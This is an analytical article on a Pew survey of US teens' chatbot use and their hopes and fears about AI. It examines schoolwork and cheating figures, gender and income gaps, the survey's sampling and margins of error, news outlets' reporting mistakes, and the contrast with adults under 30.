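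Nearly all teens who use chatbots for schoolwork find them at least somewhat helpful, and 26% of all teens find them extremely or very helpful. But Pew asked how helpful chatbots had been "for completing your schoolwork", which isn't the same as learning from it. A teen who had a chatbot do a whole worksheet could call it extremely helpful and still believe they had learned nothing, so these figures don't contradict the fear of overreliance.

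Use has been growing, although the surveys aren't directly comparable. *More than half of teens use chatbots for schoolwork, survey finds* (The Star, 2026) reports that Pew found 13% of teens had used ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2023 and 26% in 2024. Those surveys asked only about ChatGPT, while the new one covers any chatbot, so some of the jump to 54% comes from the wording. RAND kept its question the same and found that the share of students using AI for homework rose from 48% to 62% between May and December 2025, mostly because of middle and high school students, according to eSchool News (2026). RAND's sample is older than Pew's, with ages from 12 to 29. In 2026 the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the US children's media charity Common Sense Media, put the figure for teens at 70%. Pew's 54% is therefore best read as the level in autumn 2025, not the current one.

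Poorer teens are more likely to rely heavily on chatbots for schoolwork. McClain and colleagues found that 20% of teens in households earning under $30,000 a year did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help, compared with 7% in households earning $75,000 or more. Schwartz and Diliberti's RAND report, *Higher-Income Parents Use AI More* (2026), seems to describe the opposite gap. It reports that better-off parents encourage their teens more to use AI, and that this contributes to an income gap in AI use for schoolwork. Both could be true if richer teens are more likely to use AI at all and poorer teens who use it rely on it for more of their work. The surveys are also a year apart.

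### Cheating

In Pew's survey, 59% of all teens said students at their school use chatbots to cheat at least somewhat often: 34% said extremely or very often, and 25% said somewhat often. Another 14% said rarely or never, and 15% weren't sure.

The 59% is a share of all teens, including the 12% whom Pew didn't ask because they were homeschooled or had never heard of chatbots. Among the 1,256 teens it did ask, the figure was 67%. The 59% also counts "somewhat often" as regular, and without those answers it drops to 34%.

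These answers don't measure how many students cheat. If 20 students in a school of 1,000 use a chatbot to cheat every week and everybody knows about it, all 1,000 could truthfully say it happens very often. Teens may also be repeating rumours, since the question included the words "as far as you know". Those who had used chatbots for schoolwork were more likely to think cheating happened regularly (76% did). They may see more of it, or go to schools where everyone uses AI more. Some may assume that others do what they do.

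Pew let teens decide what counts as cheating, so a teen who counted any help with an essay would have reported more cheating than a classmate who counted only copied answers.

### What teens expect of education

The only forecasts about education in Pew's survey came from teens who raised the subject themselves. About 2% of all teens wrote that AI would be good for students or schooling, and about 1% wrote that it would be bad. Another 6% mentioned learning or information as a benefit to society. These are too few to tell whether teens as a whole are hopeful or worried about the future of schools.

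Teens who have similar experiences with AI now may still expect different things from it. A ninth grader who finds a chatbot helpful may expect excellent AI tutors by 2045, or may expect students to stop learning to write. A teen who sees classmates cheating might blame AI, or might think that schools will soon assign different kinds of work. Pew could have learned more by comparing the forecasts of teens who see a lot of cheating with those of teens who see little, but it hasn't published that breakdown.

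Some students use AI for schoolwork even though they think it harms critical thinking. In December 2025, RAND found that 62% of students used AI for homework and 67% said that using AI for schoolwork harmed critical thinking. Those shares add up to 129%, so at least 29% of students must be in both groups. Pew's totals don't establish a similar overlap among teens, because the roughly 9% who wrote about overreliance or lost thinking could all be among the 45% who don't use chatbots for schoolwork. Finding out whether students are right about the harm would take research on learning rather than a poll.

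In a later survey for Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026), teens picked the three skills they thought would matter most for their future. Working well with other people came first, at 55%, followed by fact checking and critical thinking at 50% and understanding complex information at 48%. Only 21% picked using AI tools effectively. The boy who told Pew that people must learn AI or fall behind may therefore be in a minority, although many teens could have thought AI skills useful without putting them in their top three.

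## Which teens are more hopeful?

Boys are more hopeful about AI than girls. McClain and colleagues found that 41% of boys expect AI to have a positive impact on them personally over the next 20 years, compared with 30% of girls. For society, the figures are 35% and 27%. Their report doesn't break the forecasts down in any other way.

Both gaps are statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce gaps this large. But they are differences of degree, since most boys (59%) did not give a positive answer about their own lives, and girls made up about four in ten of the teens who did.

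Pew published only the positive answers by gender, so we don't know how many of the other 70% of girls expect AI to harm them, expect equal good and bad, or are unsure. The gender gap would need a different explanation if girls are more often afraid than boys than if they are more often unsure.

Boys also rate some of AI's current abilities higher than girls do. More boys than girls said AI would do better than people at customer service (36% to 27%), driving (27% to 19%) and teaching a skill (37% to 31%). Pew found no gender difference for medical diagnosis, songwriting or hiring. The driving gap fits a 2022 Pew finding that US women were more concerned than men about driverless cars.

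### The same gap among adults and experts

Men and women differ in much the same way. The table shows the percentage of each group that gave a positive answer and the gap in percentage points.

| Group and question | Male | Female | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teens, impact on them personally (2025) | 41 | 30 | 11 |
| Teens, impact on society (2025) | 35 | 27 | 8 |
| Adults, impact on them personally (2026) | 29 | 17 | 12 |
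| Adults, impact on society (2026) | 22 | 11 | 11 |
| AI experts, more likely to benefit than harm them (2024) | 81 | 64 | 17 |
| AI experts, impact on the US (2024) | 63 | 36 | 27 |

Teens are more hopeful than adults about AI's effect on their own lives, and girls are about as hopeful as men. The gap between boys and girls is about as wide in percentage points as the gap between men and women, but it is proportionally smaller because more teens are hopeful. Boys are about 1.4 times as likely as girls to expect a positive effect, while men are 1.7 times as likely as women.

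For adults, Pew Research Center published all the answers by gender. When asked about themselves, 33% of women and 27% of men were negative, 22% of women and 16% of men were unsure, and 27% of each gave the mixed answer. The 12-point gap in hope between women and men is therefore half worry and half uncertainty. On the question about society, the gap is mostly worry, as women were seven points more likely to be negative and three points more likely to be unsure. If girls resemble women, about half the gap between girls and boys on the personal question comes from girls who don't know what to expect, but this is a guess because Pew hasn't published their other answers.

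The expert figures come from *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, for which McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,013 authors and presenters from AI conferences. According to Pew Research Center's *Public and expert predictions for AI’s next 20 years*, female experts were about twice as likely as male experts to expect AI to have a negative impact on the US (23% vs. 12%) or a mixed one (36% vs. 19%). These results represent only the experts who replied, and the conferences ranged from technical research to policy and ethics. If the women who replied work on AI's social effects more often than the men do, that could explain part of the gap.

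### Do boys use AI more?

Boys are no more likely than girls to use AI, so greater familiarity with it doesn't seem to explain why boys are more hopeful. Faverio and Sidoti found that 63% of boys and 64% of girls use chatbots, with a gap of no more than two points for any of the six chatbots Pew asked about. Boys and girls also use chatbots for broadly the same tasks.

Boys and girls are equally likely to use chatbots, so chatbot use alone can't explain the 11-point gap between them in hopefulness about their own future. If half of chatbot users and a fifth of non-users were hopeful, regardless of gender, then 39% of boys and 39% of girls would be hopeful. Something else must differ between boys and girls, such as how they use chatbots, what they make of the experience, or what they believe about AI for other reasons.

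Recent changes among adults also count against the idea that use explains hope. In 2024, men were 11 points more likely than women to use chatbots. Gottfried and colleagues found that by February 2026 the gap had almost closed, with 50% of men and 47% of women using them. The gap in hope should have narrowed too, but there is no sign that it did. In 2024, 22% of men and 12% of women expected AI to be good for the United States. In 2026, 22% of men and 11% of women expected it to be good for society. The comparison is rough because Pew had changed the wording of both the use question and the forecast.

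Having ever used a chatbot is a crude measure of familiarity, though, and men are still ahead on finer measures. They are more likely than women to use chatbots daily (27% to 20%), to have heard a lot about AI (55% to 41%) and to feel extremely or very confident using chatbots (22% to 15%). They are also more likely to say chatbots help their productivity (35% to 25%).

Among adults, 29% of those who had heard a lot about AI were positive about its effect on them, compared with 17% of those who had heard a little and 8% of those who had heard nothing. If men and women who had heard the same amount about AI were equally hopeful, about 23% of men and 21% of women would be positive. By this rough estimate, awareness would account for about two points of the 12-point gap between men and women. Daily use and confidence may account for more, but Pew hasn't published adults' forecasts broken down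 by either.

Less is known about teens. Faverio and Sidoti report differences in daily use by race and age, but not by gender, which suggests that boys and girls use chatbots about equally often. Pew gives racial but not gender breakdowns of teens' confidence with chatbots and how helpful they find them for schoolwork, so girls may still get less out of chatbots than boys do.

The gender gap among experts is another problem for the familiarity explanation. People who present research at AI conferences know the subject well, yet the men and women among them differ more in their views than men and women in general.

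### Why might girls be warier?

Most research on this question covers adults, and some of it looks at whether they use AI rather than whether they are hopeful about it. These studies can suggest explanations for the gap among teens but can't confirm them.

The best-supported explanation is that women are more averse to uncertainty. Northeastern Global News' *Faced with uncertainty, women are more skeptical of AI than men* (2026) describes a study by Beatrice Magistro and colleagues, published in PNAS Nexus in January 2026. According to Caltech, YouGov surveyed about 3,000 people in the United States and Canada in November 2023 through an opt-in panel. Respondents rated how much they agreed that the risks of generative AI outweigh its benefits. On a scale up to 10, women averaged 4.87 and men 4.38, according to NDTV. Both scores are below the middle of the scale, so neither group, on average,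 thought the risks were greater.

The researchers also measured people's general attitude to risk, for example by offering a choice between a guaranteed $1,000 and a 50% chance of $2,000. The two are worth the same on average, so people who take the guaranteed money are avoiding risk for its own sake. Magistro's team concluded that the gender gap in views of AI came mainly from women's greater aversion to risk and their greater exposure to AI's possible harms, such as losing their jobs.

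In another part of the study, the researchers varied how certain it was that AI would create jobs. Men and women supported AI about equally when the job gains were guaranteed, but women became significantly more sceptical when the gains were uncertain. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the uncertainty themselves.

Pew asked teens about the next 20 years, which are very uncertain. If girls share this aversion, fewer girls than boys should give a positive answer, even if they use and like chatbots just as much. More girls should also choose "not sure", as women do. Pew could check this with data it already has. But the study didn't include children, and its experiment was about jobs, which are only part of what Pew's teens had to consider.

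The evidence on exposure to job loss is weaker. Fortune (2026) reports that women saw AI as riskier than men did both in jobs that AI complements and in jobs it could automate, so differences in occupation can't be the whole explanation. Most teens don't have an occupation yet, though girls may already be thinking about the jobs they want. And in *The social anatomy of AI anxiety*, a study of 1,151 people, men scored slightly higher than women on anxiety about being replaced at work and about interacting with AI. Women scored slightly higher on fear of a machine revolt and on a scale labeled "technoparanoia".

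Another possibility is that girls give more weight to AI's harm to other people. Stephany and Duszynski (2026), in *Women Worry, Men Adopt?*, analysed surveys of 9,172 UK adults from 2023 and 2024. They found that 20.9% of men and 15.5% of women used generative AI for personal purposes at least once a week. The gap was especially wide among people who worried about AI's effects on society, particularly on mental health and the environment. Among young, digitally skilled people with many such worries, the gap exceeded 45 percentage points. Concern about society seems more strongly linked to avoiding AI among women than among men.

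US teens don't fit this pattern well, because girls are less hopeful than boys but use chatbots just as much. Perhaps homework gives girls a reason to use AI despite their doubts. Pew's question about ever using a chatbot also counts teens who use one less than weekly, so it could hide reluctant, infrequent use among girls. The UK study treats worry as a possible cause of lower use and doesn't establish why women worry more.

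Confidence may play a part too. Stephany and Duszynski cite several studies in which women rated their knowledge of AI tools lower than men did and felt less able to use them well. *Gender differences in artificial intelligence* points out that stereotypes about girls' ability in science and technology persist despite insufficient evidence of any inborn difference. Women make up about a quarter of the world's technology workforce. A boy who pictures himself working in technology has a reason to expect AI to be good for him, and a girl who has learned to see technology as a male field may not have that reason. This could explain the gap on the personal question, but it is less clear why it would make girls more pessimistic about society. Female AI experts are also less hopeful than their male colleagues, even though they have overcome whatever kept other women out of the field.

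Finally, girls may have more to fear from AI. Euronews (2026) lists sexually explicit deepfakes (realistic fake images or videos) among the harms that have disproportionately affected women. A girl who has seen this happen to a classmate has good reason to be wary, but the article gives no evidence that such experiences explain the difference in attitudes. The teens' reasons that Pew published don't help much, since they have no separate category for fake sexual images. Such answers would probably count as misuse, which few teens mentioned and Pew doesn't break down by gender.

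### Race, income and age

Pew has published differences by race, ethnicity and household income in how teens use chatbots, but not in what they expect from AI. The figures below are percentages of all teens in each group and come from Faverio and Sidoti and from McClain and colleagues.

| | White | Hispanic | Black |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ever use a chatbot | 58 | 68 | 69 |
| Use one daily | 22 | 33 | 35 |
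| Do all or most schoolwork with a chatbot's help | 6 | 16 | 18 |
| Find chatbots extremely or very helpful for schoolwork | 22 | 32 | 38 |
| Are extremely or very confident using chatbots | 23 | 26 | 37 |
| Have used one for emotional support or advice | 8 | 13 | 21 |

The differences in chatbot use in this table don't show that Black and Hispanic teens are more hopeful about AI. Boys and girls differ in hope despite using chatbots equally, so groups that differ in use could be equally hopeful. The racial differences may also have little to do with AI, since Black and Hispanic teens are about twice as likely as White teens to be online almost constantly. According to Dataconomy, Michelle Faverio of Pew told TechCrunch that the differences fit a wider pattern in teens' use of technology but that it was "tough to speculate" about the reasons.

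Teens in households earning $75,000 or more are more likely than those in households earning under $30,000 to have used a chatbot (66% to 56%), but much less likely to rely on one for most of their schoolwork. So even if use were a sign of hope, which income group seemed more hopeful would depend on the kind of use measured.

Among adults, the groups that use chatbots more are sometimes more hopeful about AI. Gottfried and colleagues found that 66% of upper-income adults use chatbots and 34% are positive about AI's effect on them. Among lower-income adults, 41% use chatbots and 17% are positive. Of the racial and ethnic groups, Asian adults are the most likely to use chatbots, at 70%, and the most hopeful, at 41%. But adults under 30 use chatbots more than any other age group and are the most negative about AI's effect on their own lives. Pew had too few Asian teens to report their answers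 separately, so it can't show whether they are as hopeful as Asian adults.

Among teens aged 15 to 17, 68% use chatbots, compared with 57% of those aged 13 and 14. Pew hasn't published teens' forecasts by age or by chatbot use, although the sample's 894 users and more than 500 non-users are large enough groups to compare. The sample included only 279 Black teens, so a comparison by race would be less precise and could miss a modest difference.

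Pew may have checked for such differences and found none worth reporting, or it may not have published them. Its June 2026 report on adults includes a full table of forecasts by gender, race, age, income, political party and how much people had heard about AI. That report also mentions the gender gap among teens, but it links to the February figures.

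## How far can the figures be trusted, and were they reported correctly?

Clearly more teens are hopeful than worried about AI's effect on their own lives, but the two groups are nearly equal when it comes to its effect on society. Most news outlets paid more attention to homework, cheating and emotional support than to either forecast, and some misreported other figures from the survey.

### From 3,516 parents to 1,458 teens

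Pew reached the teens through their parents, who already belonged to Ipsos's KnowledgePanel. Ipsos originally recruited panel members by dialling random telephone numbers, and since 2009 it has drawn random addresses from a US Postal Service list. It gives members internet access and a device if they need them. Ipsos invited a random sample of the members who had said in an earlier survey that they had a child aged 13 to 17.

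The table follows the sample from the invitation to the final count, using the figures that McClain and colleagues give in their methodology.

| Stage | Households remaining | Lost at this stage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ipsos invited the parent | 3,516 | – |
| Parent answered the screening questions | 2,331 | 1,185 |
| Parent confirmed having a child aged 13 to 17 | 2,067 | 264 |
| Parent agreed to let Ipsos contact the teen | 1,618 | 449 |
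| Teen started the survey | 1,506 | 112 |
| Teen reached the end | 1,461 | 45 |
| Pair passed the quality check | 1,458 | 3 |

The quality check removed three cases with a third or more of the questions skipped. If a household had several teens of the right age, Ipsos picked one at random, so parents couldn't choose the keenest child.

Parents had far more influence than teens over who took part. Of the 606 eligible households that dropped out, 449 did so because the parent didn't consent to Ipsos contacting the teen. When parents did consent, nine in ten teens finished the survey.

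### Two response rates

McClain and colleagues report a response rate of 45%, or 1,458 of 3,252. The 3,252 includes everyone Ipsos invited except the 264 parents who turned out to be ineligible. It still counts the 1,185 who never answered the screening questions, some of whom probably had no teen at home, since 11% of the parents who did answer were ineligible. Allowing for that raises the rate to 47%.

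Both figures start from people who were already on the panel. Most households that Ipsos asks to join never do, and many that join later leave. The cumulative response rate takes these earlier losses into account:

8% × 33% × 45% ≈ 1.2%

Of the people Ipsos asked to join the panel, 8% agreed, and 33% of those who joined were still active when the teen survey began. So out of every 1,000 people asked, about 80 joined, 26 were still active and 12 would have completed a survey like this one.

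### Does the low response rate matter?

A low response rate biases a result only if the people who didn't take part would have answered differently from those who did. The bias equals the share who didn't take part multiplied by the difference between the two groups' average answers, so survey researchers generally treat the response rate as a poor guide to accuracy. The same survey can be badly off on one question, such as how often people volunteer, and accurate on another.

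We can work out how different the missing teens would need to be to overturn Pew's results. Among the 45% who took part, positive views of AI's effect on their own lives lead negative ones by 21 points. If we ignore the weighting and assume nothing about the other 55%, negative views would have to lead by 17 points among the missing teens to cancel that, which would be an extraordinary difference of 38 points between the two groups. On the society question, negative views would only have to lead by 4 points among the missing teens, a difference of 9, which is quite possible.

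This calculation is not reassuring about the earlier losses, because active panel members are such a small share of the people Ipsos asked to join. If the rest were evenly split on AI, the true lead would be close to zero. So the results depend on the assumption that being on the panel has little to do with what a family thinks of AI.

That assumption is reasonable but probably not quite true. People join KnowledgePanel to answer surveys on many subjects, so few can have refused because of their views on AI. But people willing to keep filling in online questionnaires are probably more comfortable with technology than those who aren't, and their children may be too. Giving people a device removes a practical obstacle but doesn't bring in those who dislike being online. Any such bias most likely makes teens look somewhat too hopeful on both questions, but it should distort the gap between them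 less, because the same teens answered both.

Some teens had no chance of taking part. Pew's results cover only those who live with their parents, so they exclude teens in group homes or juvenile detention, for example. The postal address list may cover as much as 98% of the population, but estimates from some studies are in the low 90s. Pew ran the survey in English and Spanish, so parents who read neither language couldn't complete it. These groups are too small to change the overall percentages much, but the teens in them may have quite different expectations of AI.

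### Parents' consent and parents' presence

Parents withheld consent in 449 eligible households (22%). They may have been protecting their child's privacy, or the teen may have been busy or uninterested. Some may distrust technology and the companies behind it, which would matter most here because their children may share the distrust. If the teens in those households were 10 points less likely than the others to be positive about AI's effect on their own lives, including them would lower the 36% to about 34%. That difference would be smaller than the margin of error Pew reports.

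Ipsos has background information on its panel members, so Pew could check whether the parents who refused differ from those who agreed. Pew hasn't published such a comparison.

Parents may also have influenced the answers of teens who did take part. The teens filled in the questionnaire online, with no interviewer to impress, but Pew doesn't report whether a parent was in the room. Privacy matters most when an honest answer could get someone into trouble. For instance, teenagers tend to report more drug use in surveys taken at school than at home. A prediction about AI in 2045 is unlikely to get a teen into trouble, so teens had little reason to hide what they thought. Some may have repeated a parent's opinion, but they could have done that without the parent present.

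The questions about what teens do with chatbots are more vulnerable to underreporting, because a teen with a parent nearby might not want to admit that a chatbot does most of their homework or that they ask it for emotional support. However, 64% of teens reported using chatbots, while only 51% of parents said their teen did. This is some evidence that teens were frank, since at least some seem to have disclosed use their parents didn't know about, although 28% of parents weren't sure. Other teens may still have hidden their use, in which case the true gap is wider.

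*More Than Half Of U.S. Teens Use Chatbots To Help With Homework*, in the education newsletter curmudgucation, reports that Pew's figures for use seemed very low to some educators. Teachers see a lot of student work, so their impression deserves some weight. But they can't always tell who used a chatbot, and a few obvious cases can make a habit seem universal. Even if teens did under-report their use, that wouldn't mean they also misreported their forecasts.

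### Why 1,458 teens count as about 880

Ipsos invited more Black and Hispanic parents than a proportional sample would have contained. This is called oversampling, and its purpose is to include enough people from smaller groups to report on them separately. Ipsos also offered Black panel members $40 for completing the survey, compared with $10 for others, and sent an additional reminder to Hispanic parents who hadn't replied. The final sample included 279 Black teens and 492 Hispanic teens, who together made up just over half of it.

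Without weighting, an oversample would pull the national figures towards the views of these two groups. Weighting counts each of their members a little less and other teens a little more. McClain and colleagues first weighted the parents to account for each parent's chance of selection. They then adjusted for the choice of one teen per household and matched the teens to the population using a procedure called raking. Raking adjusts the weights to fit one characteristic, then the next, and repeats the cycle until the sample fits all of them. The characteristics included age, gender, race, ethnicity, region, household income, household size and language proficiency.

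None of these benchmarks measures how a family feels about technology. If the panel has too many technology enthusiasts among, say, high-income families in the Midwest, weighting will correct the share of such families in the sample but not the share of enthusiasts among them.

Weighting also makes the results less precise, because a few teens with large weights can sway them. The cost is visible in Pew's margin of error. For a result near 50%, a simple random sample of n people has a margin, in percentage points, of

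98 ÷ √n

A simple random sample of 1,458 people would have a margin of error of 98 ÷ √1,458, or about 2.6 points, but Pew reports 3.3. A simple random sample with a 3.3-point margin would have (98 ÷ 3.3)², or about 880, people, which is the survey's effective sample size. Pew gave up some overall precision to get better information about Black and Hispanic teens.

### Which leads are secure?

The margin of error is about 4.5 points for the personal lead and 5 points for the society lead, so the personal lead is probably between 16.5 and 25.5 points and the society lead between 0 and 10. The society lead is therefore at the conventional boundary of statistical significance. With a simple random sample of 1,458 teens, its margin would have been 3.9 points, and the lead would have been statistically significant.

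These margins are approximations based on rounded figures, and the rounding matters for the question about society. The 31% could be anything from 30.5% to 31.5%, and the 26% anything from 25.5% to 26.5%, so the unrounded lead is between 4 and 6 points. It would exceed the margin at 6 points but not at 4. Pew could settle this with its unrounded data, but a result that depends on the first decimal place is weak evidence either way. It is safer to say that teens are divided about AI's effect on society than that they are optimistic about it.

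The gap between 36% positive for themselves and 31% positive for society is also 5 points, but it is more reliable. The same teens answered both questions, so an unusually optimistic sample would raise both figures and leave the difference much the same. The margin of error depends on how many teens were positive on only one of the two questions. By the same kind of calculation, chance could explain the gap only if more than about 58% of teens were, or 37% if rounding has exaggerated the gap by a full point. Pew hasn't published this share, but one that high would be surprising because the questions are nearly identical. The 11-point gap in negative answers is larger than its margin of error however many teens were negative on only one question.

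Differences between boys and girls are less precise. Combining the margins of error for boys (4.5 points) and girls (4.8) gives a margin of about 6 points for the difference between them. Boys' 11-point lead in hope about their own lives could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 17 points, and their 8-point lead in hope about society anywhere from 2 to 14. Boys are very probably more hopeful than girls, but the survey gives only a rough estimate of how much more.

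### What the news led with

Pew itself put schoolwork first. The lines under the report's title first give the share of teens who use chatbots for schoolwork, then mention emotional support, and finally say that more teens expect AI to be positive for them than negative. They don't mention how teens expect AI to affect society. McClain also told a reporter that the most revealing results were about education.

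Many news outlets also led with schoolwork, including eWeek, in *Over Half of US Teens Use AI for Schoolwork, Pew Data Shows* (Jungco, 2026), and The Star. Fortune's *More than half of teens are using AI for schoolwork* (Angelo, 2026) added that many parents don't know about it. Sherwood News's *More US teens are using AI for studying* (Giles) combined schoolwork with teens' mixed feelings about AI, which at least pointed towards the forecasts.

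Some coverage focused on cheating. *Are Teens Just Using AI to Cheat?* (Prothero, 2026), in Education Week, opened with educators' fear that AI now does too much of students' work and thinking. The technology site Slashdot used a Pew phrase about cheating in its headline, *America's Teenagers Say AI Cheating Has Become a Regular Feature*. It also repeated a useful caution from The New York Times that the survey hadn't asked students whether they had used chatbots to write essays.

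TechCrunch's *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support* (Silberling, 2026) takes its headline figure from the least common of the eight uses Pew asked about. That may still be the right story to tell, since a rare use can be the most dangerous one. But a reader who saw only headlines would not have learned that 36% of teens expect AI to improve their lives.

CBS News' *Teens are using AI frequently in their daily lives* concentrated on parents who were unaware of their teens' AI use. It covered the teens' forecasts in one sentence, with no percentages, and left out the comparison between their own lives and society. Jungco gave the forecasts a separate section and reported all four main percentages correctly. The section's heading was less accurate because it said that teens "worry about society", although slightly more of them were positive than negative about AI's effect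 on society.

Courthouse News Service, which mainly covers legal news, gave the forecasts the most prominence. Its article, *Survey* (2026), reported in the line below the headline that nearly four in ten teens expect AI to have positive effects on their lives. The article also gave both sets of percentages correctly and quoted McClain, who called it "striking" that more teens expected AI to be good for them than bad.

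Editors had good reason to prefer the findings about homework, because parents and teachers can act on them now, while a teenager's guess about 2045 is hard to turn into advice. But as a result, the public learned more about what teens do with chatbots than about what they expect from AI.

### Mistakes in the coverage

The most common mistake was applying a percentage to the wrong group. The California School Boards Association's *A top reason teens are using AI chatbots is homework help* reported a share of all teens as a share of chatbot users. Duffy's *Nearly a third of American teens interact with AI chatbots daily*, CNN's December article on the first report from the same survey (by Faverio and Sidoti), reported a share of all teens as a share of daily users. Scientific American's *Teen AI Chatbot Use Surges, Raising Mental Health Concerns* reported that figure correctly.

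| Source | What it reported | What Pew found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CSBA | 48% of chatbot users have used one to research a topic for school | 48% of all teens have |
| Duffy | 16% of daily users use chatbots several times a day or almost constantly | 16% of all teens do, which is more than half of daily users |
| CBS News | 4 in 10 parents talk to their teens about AI use | 54% do and 42% don't |
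| Courthouse News Service | 74% of parents accept chatbot help with school | 58% do |
| Courthouse News Service | 25% of parents accept chatbots for emotional support | 18% do |
| Courthouse News Service | 30% of teens with a positive view cited efficiency | 30% said AI makes life better or easier, and 19% cited efficiency or productivity |

The CBS News mistake changes the story most. It reported that most parents don't discuss chatbots with their teens, when most say they do. Its figure roughly matches the share of parents who don't, so CBS News probably swapped the two groups. The Courthouse News figures make parents look more relaxed about chatbots than they are.

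Other problems came from joining findings that Pew had kept separate. Pew's published questions asked parents only whether their teen used chatbots at all, but Angelo's headline could lead readers to think that many parents don't know their teens use AI for schoolwork. Courthouse News said 35% of teens used chatbots for "editing or writing", but Pew had asked only about editing something the teen had already written, a large difference for anyone worried about cheating.

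Some of the imprecision came from Pew's own wording. Its question about cheating offered the answer "somewhat often", but the report's text and chart title describe the combined result as cheating "at least sometimes". Jungco then wrote that 76% of teens who use chatbots for schoolwork reported that students "occasionally" use them to cheat. Each wording is a little weaker than the last, and "occasionally" no longer conveys the frequency that teens reported.

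CBS News also mixed up the two forecasts. It introduced one boy's comment about propaganda by writing that some teens are wary of how the technology will affect "their lives". The boy was explaining why he expected AI to be bad for society, and he may be hopeful about its effect on his own life. The mistake is easy to make because Pew's report puts the teens' reasons right after a chart showing both forecasts.

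CBS News, Courthouse News and eWeek all correctly stated that the teens had answered in autumn 2025. That date would also have been easy to get wrong, since Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed adults about AI in the month the teen report came out. In April, Education Week corrected Prothero's article to make clear that Pew had conducted the survey.

### Hope or resignation?

Teens who answered positively aren't necessarily enthusiastic about AI. Some may expect it to arrive whether they want it or not and have decided to make the best of it. Courthouse News quoted one boy's phrase "force multiplier" as hopeful but left out his warning that people who don't learn to use AI will be left behind.

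Pew's list of reasons gives a rough idea of how common this attitude is. Among teens who were positive about society, 8% wrote that technology is evolving or is the future. That is a reason to expect more AI, but not in itself a reason to expect it to do good. If we didn't count those teens as positive, the positive share for society would fall from 31% to between 28% and 29%, and its lead over the negative share would shrink to 2 or 3 points. This only illustrates how little it would take to erase the lead, because some of those teens were surely glad about the future they described, and some resigned teens may have given other reasons.

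Pew has no such list for teens' own lives, so we can't tell which of the 36% are eager and which are resigned. Most of them chose "somewhat positive", an answer either group could give.

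## Why are teens more hopeful than adults in their twenties?

Adults in their twenties have turned sharply against AI since 2024, which probably explains much of the difference. Teens had not turned against it as much when Pew surveyed them in autumn 2025, perhaps because few were looking for a career yet. Chance, question wording and the way Pew recruited the two samples seem to explain much less.

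### How big is the difference?

In February 2026, Gottfried and colleagues asked 5,119 US adults to make the same two forecasts. The table compares their answers with the teens' as percentages of each group, leaving out mixed answers.

| Group | Themselves: positive | Themselves: negative | Themselves: not sure | Society: positive | Society: negative | Society: not sure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
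| Teens 13–17 | 36 | 15 | 17 | 31 | 26 | 8 |
| Adults 18–29 | 20 | 37 | 12 | 14 | 48 | 8 |
| Adults 30–49 | 26 | 30 | 17 | 17 | 39 | 12 |
| Adults 50–64 | 24 | 28 | 19 | 18 | 38 | 12 |
| Adults 65+ | 17 | 28 | 29 | 15 | 35 | 21 |
| All adults | 23 | 31 | 19 | 16 | 40 | 13 |

Teens are more hopeful on both questions than adults of any age, while adults under 30, the age group just above them, are the most likely to expect harm.

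Pew's 18-to-29 group contains 723 people and has a margin of error of 4.3 points. Combined with the teens' 3.3 points, that gives a margin for the difference between the two groups of

√(3.3² + 4.3²) ≈ 5.4 points

The differences are 16 and 22 points on the personal question and 17 and 22 on the society question. These are about three to four times the margin of error, so chance can't explain them.

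On the personal question, positive answers lead by 21 points among teens, while negative answers lead by 17 among adults under 30, so the groups' net scores (positive minus negative) are 38 points apart. On the society question, they are 39 points apart. Each of these figures has a margin of error of about 8 points.

The gap between people's expectations for themselves and for society, by contrast, is almost the same in both groups. Among adults under 30, negative answers are 11 points less common on the personal question than on the society question, the same difference as among teens. Positive answers are six points more common, compared with five among teens. Whatever makes people more hopeful for themselves than for society seems to affect both groups about equally, so it can't explain why young adults are gloomier than teens about both their own lives and society.

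The "adults in their twenties" here include 18- and 19-year-olds, some of whom are still at school. Pew hasn't published the teens' or the adults' forecasts by narrower age bands, so we can't tell from its figures whether hope drops suddenly when people leave school or fades gradually from 13 to 29.

### Did both groups answer the same questions?

The society question had the same wording and the same six answers in both surveys, and it came before the personal question in both. The personal question differed only in its opening "And", which adults didn't see.

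The questions leading up to the forecasts differed more. Teens had just read a definition of AI. Pew dropped its definition for adults in 2026 and instead asked them to name the first type of AI that came to mind. Chatbots were the most common answer, at 29%, but 8% named robots or science fiction, including films such as "The Terminator", and 4% gave a negative view of AI. Adults then estimated how often they interact with AI and made their two forecasts one after the other, with no writing task in between.

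Adults who had just been thinking about killer robots may well have taken a darker view of the next 20 years, which could have made adults look a little gloomier than teens. The effect is unlikely to have been large, since few adults gave such answers. It also doesn't explain well why adults under 30 are gloomier than those in their thirties and forties, since adults of all ages went through the same steps. The teens' writing task can't explain the difference on the society question either, because teens did it after answering that question.

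### Two different panels

The adults belong to the American Trends Panel, while the teens' parents belong to Ipsos's KnowledgePanel. Both panels now recruit from random postal addresses. Both surveys had very low cumulative response rates of 3% for the adults and 1.2% for the teens.

Pew also weights the two samples differently. It adjusts the adult sample to match the population on how often people use the internet, as well as on religion, party and voting. McClain and colleagues matched the teens to the population on demographic characteristics. The teen weighting would therefore be less likely to correct for any surplus of families who are keen on technology.

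The teens' parents in the survey may be more aware of AI than most parents of teenagers. In Pew Research Center's topline, 55% of them had heard a lot about AI chatbots in autumn 2025. Among the American Trends Panel's members in February 2026, after several more months of news about AI, the figure was 52% for those aged 30 to 49 and 35% for those aged 50 to 64. Most parents of teenagers are between 30 and 64, so we might have expected the parents' figure to be below 52%. But parents can also hear about chatbots from their teenagers, so those in the survey may be typical.

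Even if the teens do come from unusually well-informed families, this would mostly raise the hopeful share. Adults who have heard a lot about AI are more likely to be positive about its effect on them than those who have heard a little, but 31% of both groups are negative. Having too many well-informed families in the sample would therefore do little to explain why the negative share is 22 points lower among teens than among young adults.

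Parents could keep their children out of the survey, but that can't explain the 22-point gap either. Even if every teen whose parent refused consent expected AI to be bad for them, including those teens would raise the negative share from 15% to about 33%, still below the 37% among young adults. The much larger losses when Ipsos recruited the panel are harder to rule out, because nobody knows what those families think. But the adult panel had similar losses, and they would need to have affected the two samples very differently to produce a gap this big.

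### Young adults changed their minds

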